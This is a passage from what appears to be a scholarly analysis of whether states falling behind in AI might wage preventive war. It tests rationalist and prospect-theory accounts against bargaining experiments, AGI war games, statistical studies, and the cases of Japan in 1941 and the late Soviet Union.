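| What to observe | Dynamic differentials theory | Commitment-problem models | Loss-aversion accounts |
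|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of success get worse | Restraint once the state would probably lose | Restraint once war is worth less than the best available peace | Little change until the odds are very poor |
| The lag goes from very likely to certain | War if the state is strong, concessions if it is weak | Little change, if the lag was already likely enough to cause war | A jump in risk-taking, even by a weak state |
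| The rival makes a generous offer | Acceptance if the offer stops the decline | Acceptance if the rival cannot take it back | Acceptance if it brings leaders close to their reference point |
| Advisers reword the same forecast | No change | No change | The choice can reverse |
| The leader or the laggard strikes | The dominant military power | Either, if its power is about to fall sharply | Whichever thinks it is losing what is rightfully its own |

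**Odds of success.** Suppose intelligence officials cut their estimate of a strike's chance of success from 45 to 30 per cent. Leaders who maximise expected value and face a certain deep lag should cancel the strike, because they need at least a 40 per cent chance. Leaders who count the lag as a loss should go ahead, because they need only 24 per cent. Prospect theory also implies that leaders underreact to changes in the middle of the probability range. When the chance of success rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the chance of failure falls by 30 points, but its weight in the decision falls by only about 20.

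**Certainty.** A jump in risk-taking as decline goes from likely to certain is good evidence against the commitment model, in which the last few points of probability have no special importance. It is weaker evidence against Copeland's theory, which also predicts a change of policy when decline looks inevitable. The reason for the change can help distinguish Copeland's theory from prospect theory. In Copeland's theory, leaders turn to war after concluding that milder policies cannot work, whereas in prospect theory a firmer forecast of decline is enough, even if those policies are as likely to work as before.

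**A generous offer.** In the commitment model, leaders reject generous offers because the rival could take back what it gave. The best test of the model is therefore an offer that the rival cannot reverse. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten an adversary's survival. If the lagging state refused such a guarantee even though it made peace better on average than war, the commitment problem could not explain the refusal. Clashing reference points could explain it, which is why Maresca warns that more credible promises may achieve nothing in some disputes.

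Analysts will rarely see such a clear-cut offer. A more practical comparison is between a large one-year payment and a smaller, lasting share in the technology. The commitment model predicts leaders will care mostly about how long a benefit lasts. Prospect theory predicts they will also care whether the benefit restores something they used to have.

**Framing.** *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* reports that groups of people, including university faculty and physicians, reversed their preferences when they saw the same problem worded differently, so education doesn't obviously protect against this effect. In the running example, advisers could tell leaders that the country will keep 20 of its 50 units or that it will lose 30. A rational government should choose the same policy either way.

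A change in wording alone is the sharpest test in principle, because both rationalist accounts predict that it will have no effect. In government, though, new wording usually arrives with new evidence or a new adviser. If leaders become bolder after an official starts calling the lag "inevitable", they may have learned something new about the forecast. The test works only where records show that the estimates stayed the same.

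All three accounts could explain an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI, the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. The monopolist may be strong, faces a sharp fall in power and would be losing something it already has. An attack by the laggard would do more to distinguish between the accounts, especially if its odds were poor. The military balance needs checking first, however, because the laggard in AI could still have the stronger armed forces, and Copeland's theory would then predict that it attacks.

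### When a desperate state gambles rationally

A government can accept terrible odds without any loss aversion if there is a minimum it must keep. If its leaders are sure to fall if they do nothing, even a war they will probably lose gives them some chance of surviving. Bismarck's remark, quoted by Levy, that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death" therefore doesn't apply to them.

The government in the earlier example will fall unless it keeps at least 30 units. If it cares about nothing else, an observer who saw it attack with a 30 per cent chance of success could easily mistake it for a government acting on loss aversion. Indifference to the odds is consistent with both explanations here, but other observations can distinguish them.

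| Certainty of the deep lag | Break-even chance, government that must keep 30 units | Break-even chance, lag counts as a loss from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 10% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 24% |

The desperate government's break-even chance falls by one point for each extra point of certainty, whereas the loss-coded government's falls slowly at first and then quickly. The two also respond differently to offers. If the rival would let the state keep 28 units instead of 20, the desperate government would still lose power, so it would be as willing to strike as before, but the loss-coded government's break-even chance would rise from 24 to 45 per cent. An offer of 30 units would remove the desperate government's motive to strike. Rewording the forecast should have no effect on the desperate government.

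O'Neill, who warns against reading psychology into a risky choice, also thinks hindsight affects which choices analysts call risky. They readily describe President Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs as risk-taking, but seldom describe his successful blockade of Cuba that way.

O'Neill proposes comparing the lowest chance of success at which different decision-makers, or the same leader at different times, would take the gamble. An analyst studying a state that lags in AI could compare the odds its leaders demanded before and after they began to see the lag as a loss. If they came to accept worse odds while the consequences of success, failure and waiting stayed the same, desperation would be a poor explanation. He stresses that this would show only that the leaders had become more willing to take risks, not that they were risk-seeking in any absolute sense.

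### Where China fits

On present evidence, China belongs in the row for a shallow, uncertain lag that counts as a loss. The measured gap is a matter of months, and nothing yet shows that it will last. China's nuclear forces should protect its survival even if the gap grows. Its leaders seem to judge progress against their declared goal and their expectation of catching up, though we can be only moderately confident in this classification.

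All three accounts then predict that China will not use major force over AI. In the running example, its leaders would need a 98 per cent chance of success to prefer a strike. The accounts predict that they will instead keep investing in chips and models, try to weaken export controls, and make their nuclear forces harder to find. Some sabotage or theft would still fit the prediction, because China can lose little by either.

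The prediction changes most if the lag turns out to be deep, or if Chinese leaders come to think it is. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the nuclear deterrence that has kept superpowers from total war. If Beijing concluded that it would, it would see its lag in AI as a threat to the country's survival.

Chinese officials may also overestimate how much usable power American AI gives its owners. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Planners who think this way might treat a private laboratory's lead as a military lead long before any army had used the technology.

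A deep but uncertain lag would put China in a row where the accounts disagree. Copeland's theory would predict a harder line and more crises. The commitment model would predict a strong motive for force if leaders put the chance of the lag above about 28 per cent, although the expected destruction of a nuclear war would hold them back. Prospect theory would predict waiting. If the forecast then became certain, all three would predict force, and China's break-even chance for a strike would drop from 76 to 24 per cent. Nuclear risk makes those exact figures unreliable for China, but the direction of the change is still worrying.

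A mistake about coding matters much less while the lag is shallow. If China's leaders are really content to be fast followers, the break-even chance rises from 98 to 99 per cent and the prediction stays the same. The coding becomes important only if the lag is also deep and certain, because it then raises the break-even chance from 24 to 69 per cent. In that case the rationalist accounts predict force, while prospect theory predicts that Beijing will live with its position. The depth of the lag is therefore the first judgement to check.

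China's lag could also be shallow when it comes to survival but deep in a particular dispute, such as the one over Taiwan. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the Western Pacific, and that better targeting with AGI could help China disable those forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If the United States gained such capabilities first, it could use them to protect its forces and sink an invasion fleet. Fearon also guesses that AGI will favour defence once more than one state has it, since attackers must expose themselves to cross ground.

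Leaders in Beijing who expected permanent AI inferiority might think they were about to lose their chance of taking Taiwan by force for good, even though nobody could invade China itself. They would then have a stronger motive for a preventive attack on Taiwan than for one on American data centres. Their decision would still depend on their current odds of success, the risk of nuclear escalation, and whether they saw control of Taiwan as something they were about to lose or something they had yet to gain.

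## Testing the predictions with experiments, war games and statistics

Researchers cannot randomly make a great power fall behind, so they test the separate steps of each account on substitutes, such as students bargaining over small sums or officials playing through an invented crisis. These tests can show whether a mechanism has any effect and in which direction, but they give little idea of how often a real government would attack.

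### Bargaining while power shifts

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's bargaining model on 72 students. They played in anonymous pairs for a prize worth $1 a round. The rising player offered a share of the prize, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner, chosen by lottery, received the whole prize in every remaining round. The declining player had a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first round, but only 30 per cent in any later round.

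After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would go on. The chance that it would was 70 per cent for half of the students and 30 per cent for the others. With a 70 per cent chance, a declining player who fought at once could expect $2.13. Accepting an offer was worth only $1.56 even if the rising player gave up the entire first prize, so the model predicts war. With a 30 per cent chance, fighting was worth 80 cents and accepting up to $1.07, so the rising player could keep the peace by offering about 73 cents.

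The students played the whole experiment twice. The table shows how often declining players rejected the first offer and fought in the second run, when they understood the game better.

| First offers | Model predicts war | Model predicts peace |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more | 61% | 35% |

Players fought more often in games where the model predicted war than in games where it predicted peace, but the difference was only 12 percentage points, not the predicted 100. They kept the peace in more than a third of the games where the model predicted war.

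They also fought in half of the games that should have stayed peaceful. Many of these fights probably started with a low offer, since the average offer was 63 cents, ten cents below the minimum a rational player should accept. But declining players also refused about a third of the offers of 70 cents or more.

The 12-point difference is weak evidence by itself. If the chance of continuing had no effect, luck would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about 8 per cent of the time. For generous offers, that figure is below 1 per cent, which is much stronger evidence.

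Practice also mattered. In the first run, the two groups fought almost equally often, 54 and 55 per cent of the time. Tingley suggests that political leaders might come closer to the model's predictions because they have more experience of shifting power. But a government facing permanent AI inferiority would be doing so for the first time, so the first run may be the better guide.

Tingley kept the size of the power shift the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the depth of a lag affects behaviour. It shows more about patience and certainty. The declining player faced worse odds only if there was a second round, and fights were more common when a second round was more likely. Neither group was certain of a second round, so the experiment can't show whether the last step to certainty has a special effect, as prospect theory predicts.

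McBride and Skaperdas (2009) used a different model in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* and also found that subjects were more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important. The two independent experiments contradict the common assumption that people cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other, at least when a fight can settle who will be stronger.

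Quek (2015) compared two rationalist causes of war, private information and the commitment problem, in *Rationalist Experiments on War*. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, conflict was about as common whether or not players had private information. This suggests that better intelligence about a rival's AI might do little to prevent war if the problem is that the rival can't make binding promises about its future behavior.

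### What reduces the fighting

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) changed more features of the game in *Preventive Wars*. Their players bargained over a prize of one unit in each of two stages, and power shifted towards the rising player between the stages. If the declining player fought in either stage, the winner took both prizes. Only the declining player could start a fight, so every fight was preventive rather than preemptive.

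Suppose the declining player has a chance P of winning in the first stage and a fight costs C. Fighting at once is worth 2P − C. Accepting is worth no more than 1, because the rising player has no reason to offer anything in the second stage after handing over the whole first prize. The model therefore predicts war when

2P − C > 1.

With a 70 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 0.2, fighting is worth 1.2 and the model predicts war. If either the chance falls to 55 per cent or the cost rises to 0.5, fighting is worth 0.9 and peace is possible.

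Abbink and colleagues found that players did fight less when the shift was smaller, but the division between war and peace was much less sharp than the model predicts. Under the formula, unless fighting becomes costlier, a smaller shift can make peace possible only if the declining player starts out weaker. The experiment therefore can't fully separate fear of a large fall from confidence about winning now, which Copeland's theory treats as different causes.

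In another version, the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. This solves the commitment problem, so the model predicts peace. Fights became less common but did not disappear, so the remaining fights must have had some other cause, such as anger at an unfair offer or confusion about the game. Patell and Guest are therefore addressing a real cause of conflict when they look for promises of restraint that an AI leader could not break, though even a perfect guarantee might leave some risk.

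Abbink and colleagues also found fewer fights when the players could message each other beforehand, and when the same two people played repeatedly. Tingley, by contrast, found that a longer game made fights more likely. In the repeated version of Abbink and colleagues' game, the declining player regained their strength at the start of each new round and could respond to how the other player had treated them earlier. In Tingley's game the loss of strength lasted, which makes it more like a permanent AI lag.

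Preventive wars almost disappeared when fighting was very expensive and the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. This is the best experimental support for the rationalist prediction that nuclear powers will avoid all-out war over AI. The leader's behaviour also matters, since high costs worked best together with a generous offer. Conflict became more likely when fighting was cheap, which fits the expectation that states will turn to sabotage before war.

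These experiments are useful despite their small stakes, because the models depend on the relative sizes of the payoffs, which an experimenter can reproduce with dollars. But the players had not held the prize for a generation or promised their public to win it, so the experiments don't test whether people fight to avoid losing what they regard as theirs. In Tingley's game, a player who fought had a 30 per cent chance of ending up 20 cents down, so some of those who accepted poor offers may simply have disliked that risk.

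### Replicating prospect theory

The experiments behind prospect theory have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. So people in many countries tend to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss, and they give extra weight to certainty.

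The weaker effects suggest that Maresca's milder parameters may be more realistic than the 1992 estimates. The milder parameters give a break-even chance of 31 per cent when a deep lag is certain and counts as a loss. The replication used hypothetical choices about money, so it can't show whether the same pattern holds when a choice could destroy a country.

Researchers disagree about how strong loss aversion is. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh, on average, about 1.96 times as much as equal gains. *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2024) reanalysed data from a much smaller set of experiments on gambles and found a ratio of about 1.31.

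Putting these values into the running example, with the other 1992 parameters unchanged, shows which predictions depend on the dispute.

| Loss-aversion multiplier | Break-even chance, lag counts as a loss from 50 | Break-even chance, leaders have accepted 20 | Units needed in return for giving up 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 (1992 estimate) | 24% | 69% | 25 |
| 1.96 | 24% | 64% | 21 |
| 1.31 | 24% | 50% | 14 |

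The prediction that leaders will gamble to escape a sure loss is unaffected, because the multiplier cancels out. It is less certain that leaders who have accepted the lag will hold back, since with the lowest multiplier they would be nearly indifferent about a strike at even odds. Concessions would also be easier to agree on, because each side would need less in return for what it gave up.

### Politicians and the public

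Students and members of the public may choose differently from people who reach high office. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to the usual biases. The wording of a problem strongly affected how much risk they took, and they were more inclined than citizens to keep an existing policy or to continue a project because they had already spent money on it.

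These results support the predictions that advisers' wording can change leaders' choices and that past spending will keep a failing national AI programme going.

Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested a small group of Dutch members of parliament. The members departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. In hypothetical political choices, their reference point seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. A leader who measures gains and losses in domestic support might therefore see a lag in AI as a loss only when the public starts to notice it.

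Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes it harder to dismiss experiments on ordinary people, but the groups can still differ in particular tasks. For example, Tingley mentions research in which students and military officers looked for different information before deciding about a conflict.

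The politicians in these studies mostly came from small or medium-sized democracies and were usually legislators. None of them was choosing whether to attack another great power. The studies also leave out the leaders of authoritarian states, who reach office differently and may hear less disagreement once there.

Survey experiments on preventive strikes have mostly concerned nuclear programmes. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked British and American adults whether their country should attack another state that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and about 11 points lower in the United States, when the experimenters described that state as a democracy. People found a democracy's weapons less threatening, which suggests that support for a strike depends partly on expected hostility. No comparable set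 of experiments exists for strikes on a rival's AI. Such a strike could be harder to justify to the public, since a data centre has many peaceful uses and is not visibly a weapon.

### War games about AI

RAND has run 52 exercises about crises over AGI, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works there. Each exercise lasts two hours, and together they total more than 1,400 player hours, which implies an average of about 13 players per exercise. The players include policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

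The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to testing how leaders react to falling behind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China's Communist Party had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and wanted government support.

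Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

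This fits the rationalist prediction that leaders choose harder policies when they expect a deeper lag. It also shows how much can depend on beliefs, because people who had read the same scenario disagreed about what was at stake. But an "aggressive" response could mean investing more or relaxing energy rules, not necessarily attacking. The designers also did not assign beliefs at random, so people who already favoured a hard line towards China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

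The players also had the wrong role for a direct test, because they represented a country that might lose its lead and where a company might already have reached AGI. A state that expects permanent inferiority would have much less hope. A two-hour exercise can't reproduce the years in which leaders might get used to being behind and change their reference point.

War games have more general limits as evidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that designers usually run few games and can't control many variables, including the players' backgrounds and the decisions of the people who run the game. Players also have a strong bias towards action that real officials do not share. Analysts should therefore not treat the share of players who attack as the probability of a real attack. Comparing groups within the same game is safer, provided the designer randomly assigned the information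 each group received.

According to *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research organisation CSIS, writers who argued that AI would destabilise deterrence had relied on existing literature and illustrative war games. RAND's exercises have since added much experience. We still cannot tell from Two Moonshots whether believing in permanent inferiority causes leaders to take larger risks.

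### Counting wars and disputes

Historical data involve real leaders and real consequences, but researchers can't easily observe what those leaders expected. For example, Abbink and colleagues report that Graham Allison studied 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. That 75 per cent rate isn't the chance that a state losing its lead in AI will go to war, because Allison chose cases of serious rivalry. The count also doesn't show who started each war or whether the declining side thought its decline was permanent.

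Lemke (2003) used statistics in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* to question how much of war the preventive motive explains. Tingley cites him among those who point to severe measurement problems. For instance, a study that uses the change in power after a war began may count a shift that nobody foresaw, or miss one that the war prevented.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) tried to solve this problem by estimating the shifts in power that states could have expected beforehand. It found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. This supports both rationalist accounts, though a statistical forecast may differ from what leaders believed. The usual measures of national power count things like soldiers, population and steel production, so they would largely miss an advantage in AI until it had affected the armed forces or the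 economy.

The risk of war can rise sharply and still be low. If two states had a one in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, and an expected shift in power tripled it, they would still have a 99.7 per cent chance of staying at peace. Lemke's scepticism and Bell and Johnson's result are therefore both compatible with a preventive motive that matters in a few dangerous cases and has no visible effect in most others.

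Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison for strikes on AI. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000. States were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, when they had already fought that country, when it was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The shift in military power alone does not explain this pattern, because one country's bomb would be as powerful as another's, so expected hostility must also matter.

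An important weakness of this comparison is that the targets in those data did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas a state that wanted to stop American or Chinese AI would have to attack a country that could retaliate with them.

Statistical evidence for loss aversion in foreign policy is thinner. Berejikian and Early (2013), in *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve*, examined 100 American trade disputes and found that the United States showed more resolve when trying to avoid a loss than when seeking a gain. This supports Levy's view that states are harder to deter when they are defending a position. It also suggests that loss aversion can persist when governments make decisions through committees and ministries.

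But a government could hold out longer in a trade dispute because it values what it already has, without being any more willing to risk disaster at poor odds. The United States was also usually the stronger party and was in little danger if a negotiation failed. The study therefore tests whether leaders weigh losses more heavily than gains, but not whether they would prefer a risky strike to a sure loss.

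Time horizons are even harder to measure. Tingley describes other researchers' attempt to use economic growth, shared membership of international organisations and the time until the next election as measures of how much states value the future. He doubts that these indicators separate patience from the other things they reflect. Patience can reverse the commitment model's prediction, so an analyst applying the model to a real government has to guess one of its most important inputs.

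### Which steps have support

Each account needs several steps to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A coming loss of power makes fighting more likely | Both rationalist accounts | Good in laboratories, mixed in statistics |
| Binding promises reduce fighting | Commitment-problem models | Good in a laboratory, but some fighting remains |
| States fight when decline looks inevitable and they are still strong | Dynamic differentials theory | Historical cases, with no experiment that varies both |
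| People gamble to escape a sure loss | Loss-aversion accounts | Strong for choices about money |
| Politicians share this tendency | Loss-aversion accounts | Fair for legislators, absent for leaders of great powers |
| Leaders who have accepted a lag avoid risk | Loss-aversion accounts | Untested in a conflict between states |

The last row covers the case where the accounts' predictions differ most, and researchers could test a simple version of it in a laboratory. One group of players would hold 50 tokens for several weeks and then learn that they were about to drop to 20. A second group would hold 20 from the start. Everyone would then choose between keeping 20 and taking an even chance of 50 or nothing. Players who maximised expected value would gamble in both groups, since the gamble is worth 25 tokens on average. Based on the 1992 estimates, most of the first group would gamble and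 most of the second would not.

A positive result would show that a player's past can affect their choice even when the future they face is the same. It would still be weak evidence of how a president or a Politburo would act if they believed their country could never catch up. No experiment has studied such leaders, and the statistics do not identify governments that held this belief about any technology. The AI prediction therefore depends on combining steps that researchers have tested separately, on different people and with much smaller stakes.

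## Testing the predictions on Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s

Leaders in Tokyo in 1941 and in Moscow in the 1980s both expected to fall far behind the United States. Japan went to war, while the Soviet Union cut its forces and gave up much of its influence abroad. Both cases involve real leaders with a great deal to lose, and the Japanese records show in unusual detail what ministers and commanders told each other before they decided.

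### Japan runs short of oil

By 1941 Japan had controlled Manchuria for a decade and had been fighting in China for four years. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of the oil Japan consumed, according to HistoryNet. America's industrial base was ten times the size of Japan's, according to the introduction to the historian Eri Hotta's talk *Japan 1941* (Carnegie Council, 2013).

In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, partly to frighten the Dutch East Indies into selling oil. The United States froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch joined in what became an oil embargo. This response took the Japanese government and high command completely by surprise, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a post-war monograph on Japanese planning.

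In *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton traces the steps that followed. Ministers and military chiefs worked out policy in Liaison Conferences and confirmed it before the emperor at Imperial Conferences.

| Date in 1941 | Meeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Imperial Conference | Advance south, even at the risk of war with Britain and America |
| 6 September | Imperial Conference | Prepare for war while talks continue |
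| 12–14 October | Ministers' talks | Prime Minister Konoye asks to give way on China, and War Minister Tojo refuses |
| 23–30 October | Liaison Conference | Tojo's new cabinet re-examines the case for war |
| 5 November | Imperial Conference | War in early December unless two last offers succeed |
| 27 November | Liaison Conference | Rejection of an American note demanding withdrawal from China |
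| 1 December | Imperial Conference | Unanimous decision for war |

At the September meeting, Japan's leaders allowed about a month for diplomacy. If the talks showed no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", in the translation in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

Officials disagreed about how long the oil would last. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor in the summer of 1941 that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. But Suzuki, head of the Planning Board, which ran the war economy, expected in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilian use.

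Japan could get more oil by going to war. In late October the planners estimated how much oil it would have if it captured the southern oil fields, starting from a stock of 8.4 million tons at home.

| Year of war | Expected new supply (tons) | Expected stock at year's end (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 850,000 | 2,550,000 |
| Second | 2,600,000 | 150,000 |
| Third | 5,300,000 | 700,000 |

These figures imply that Japan would use about 5 million tons of oil in the second year and end it with about eleven days' supply. The planners left out some oil that the navy kept at its forward bases, but the margin was still tiny.

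Japanese planners also expected to lose 800,000 to 1 million gross tons of shipping a year and to build about 600,000. They thought they could make up the difference by requisitioning more ships. Losses later rose well above their estimate.

The military balance was about to get worse for Japan. Nagano put American naval strength at 10 against Japan's 7.5, but the Americans kept only 60 per cent of theirs in the Pacific, so Japan was stronger there for the moment, by 7.5 to 6. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, he warned that by late 1942 American preparations would be so advanced that Japan would find them difficult to oppose.

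### What Japan's leaders thought of their chances

Japanese commanders were confident about the opening campaign, expecting to conquer the Philippines in about 50 days, Malaya in 100 and the Dutch East Indies in 150. They were less sure about Pearl Harbor. *Operational Plans of the Japanese Navy against the United States* reports that officers concluded from secret war games in September that they had an even chance of finding the main American fleet at anchor. If the surprise worked, they expected to sink two-thirds of the large warships there and lose two or three of their own aircraft carriers.

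Nobody seems to have put a number on the chance of winning the whole war. Nagano told the September conference that Japan had no means of conquering the enemy or breaking his will to fight. Even a great naval victory would not end the war, because the Americans could draw on their superior industry. Japan's best hope was to seize the resource areas quickly and hold them, after which the outcome would depend on national strength and world events.

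The Liaison Conference repeated this view in October, in a policy review titled *Conclusions Reached After Study*. The conference also considered waiting until March 1942. Delay had diplomatic advantages, but the Americans and British were sending about 4,000 more soldiers a month to the Philippines and Malaya, and eleven new air bases there would be ready early in 1942. The high command thought an offensive would be impossible by March.

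Morton explains that Japan planned a limited war, followed by a settlement that would let it keep much of what it had taken. Japan's leaders expected the United States to prefer such a settlement to years of fighting. Admiral Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, warned that victory would require Japan to dictate peace in the White House.

### A reasoned choice or a refusal to lose?

In *A Tragic Choice*, Copeland (2011) sees Japan's 1941 attack as a desperate preventive war by leaders who chose the lesser of two evils. Trade restrictions had led them to expect economic and military decline, so they preferred to fight immediately rather than later.

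Taliaferro argues that leaders take large risks to avoid losses. His book treats the war in China and the decisions of 1940–41 as one case, in which Japan kept committing resources to a failing venture when it could have cut its losses. Levy cites both scholars for the point that bleak expectations made Japan's leaders accept great risks, but the two differ over whether the leaders' estimates justified those risks.

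The statements by Suzuki and Nagano favour Copeland's account. Both men compared alternatives, gave dates and admitted uncertainty. The October study did the same for different starting dates. The leaders also considered attacking only the British and Dutch, which Morton thinks might have kept the United States out of the war. They rejected this, perhaps wrongly, because they expected the Americans to intervene anyway from the Philippines, on Japan's flank.

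There is little sign that stress impaired the reasoning of Japan's policymakers. In *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War*, Levi and Tetlock (1980) compared the policymakers' statements from early and late in the crisis and found only weak evidence that their reasoning had become simpler.

The records on China support Taliaferro. At the conference of 5 November, Tojo argued against withdrawal by listing what Japan had already committed and lost there: a million troops, well over 100,000 dead, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen. He said all of this had to bear fruit. An expected-utility calculation would exclude these past losses and spending, since no choice can recover them. On 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's advisory Privy Council, said that further concessions would wipe out Japan's gains from its war with China in 1894.

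Japan's final offers to Washington show the same attachment. Japan offered to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina, which they had entered only that summer, in return for oil. But it wanted to keep some troops in parts of China for a period that officials informally put at 25 years. Loss aversion would explain why Japan found the older possession harder to give up, though China was also worth more to it.

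Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, coded the conference transcripts. They found that speakers' reference points were systematically related to how risky a policy they recommended, and that the group as a whole saw its options as a choice between losses.

Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, finds three faults with that study. It covers only the last months, when the talks had already stalled, so it cannot separate loss aversion from pressure to agree within the group. It treats men from rival organisations as a single decision-maker. It does too little to explain why a compromise seemed such an enormous loss to them. Kobayashi studies only the army, starting with its ambitions after the war with Russia in 1904–05. Army officers had hoped Manchuria would supply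 the resources for a long war. When it supplied too little, they pushed further into China. In 1938 the army's general staff planned to wind down the war in China, but gave in when commanders in the field objected.

This longer record is better evidence of a reference point because it predates the choice it is meant to explain. Kobayashi argues that by late November the army had to choose between complete withdrawal from China and war with the United States. War would very probably end in defeat, which would force Japan out of China anyway and bring enormous further losses, so only leaders who found withdrawal intolerable would choose war.

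Kobayashi assumes, however, that the Americans would have asked for nothing more once Japan had withdrawn. Tojo told the December conference that accepting the American terms would endanger Japan's existence. The United States could also have stopped the oil again at any time, and by then Japan could hardly have returned to China. Even a state with no loss aversion might reject such a bargain because of this commitment problem.

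Some of the most quoted evidence is also weaker than it looks. Morton quotes Prince Higashikuni, a member of the imperial family, as saying that Japan was "doomed to collapse even without war", but Higashikuni said this in 1949. If the leaders had believed it before the war, any chance of victory would have been worth taking, and loss aversion would add nothing to the explanation. But at that time Konoye was still asking why Japan could not carry on without trade and without fighting. Tojo answered that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment", a much milder outcome than collapse.

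The two readings seem to explain different parts of the decision. Copeland's explains why Japan, having refused to leave China, attacked in December instead of waiting, while Taliaferro's helps to explain the refusal. Kingston, in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, similarly describes hardliners who thought withdrawal would dishonour the sacrifices already made, and who preferred war to shame. The records do not show whether these men would have left China if Japan's oil supply could have been guaranteed. Knowing that would do most to settle the dispute.

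### What each account would have predicted for Japan

By the autumn of 1941, Japan's leaders were nearly certain that Japan would decline as long as the embargo lasted. The embargo lasted because they would not leave China, so decline was inevitable only if they ruled out withdrawal, the one policy that might have ended the embargo. They expected the decline to be deep, and Suzuki warned in November that Japan would lose the power to resist and have to yield.

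It is also fairly safe to code withdrawal as a loss for Japan. Levi and Whyte take the planned Japanese-led order in East Asia as the reference point, while Kobayashi uses Japan's position when the American note arrived, and withdrawal was a loss relative to either.

Dynamic differentials theory, in its original form, explains Japan's attack poorly. It predicts that when there are several great powers, a state so far behind in industry will concede or look for allies. Copeland's later argument about trade fits much better, because Japan had lost its imported supplies and did not expect to get them back. Levy counts Japan as an exception to his rule that weak states seldom attack, but Japan's temporary military lead in the Pacific helps explain the exception.

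Commitment-problem models predict war, even at poor odds. Suppose Japan expected that by 1943 it would have no chance of winning. With the values from the running example, a state in that position should fight now if its current chance of winning is above 12.5 per cent.

Prospect theory also predicts war, since the leaders saw a deep and nearly certain loss. The Japanese case therefore supports both prospect theory and the rationalist account, and doesn't help us choose between them. A decision to attack with a 30 per cent chance of success might have helped if the leaders had estimated that chance and we knew how much they valued peace.

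### The Soviet Union falls behind in computing

Soviet leaders feared falling behind in military technology. In October 1982 Leonid Brezhnev told the country's senior commanders that competition in this field had sharply intensified and that a lag was unacceptable.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff until September 1984, was more specific. In an interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that May, he said that long-range precision weapons and automated systems for finding and striking targets were bringing conventional arms close to weapons of mass destruction in their effect. The United States led in the electronics behind these systems.

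In 1983 Ogarkov had told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political one. He said that American children played with computers, while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. Gelb published the conversation only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it deserves less weight than the interview.

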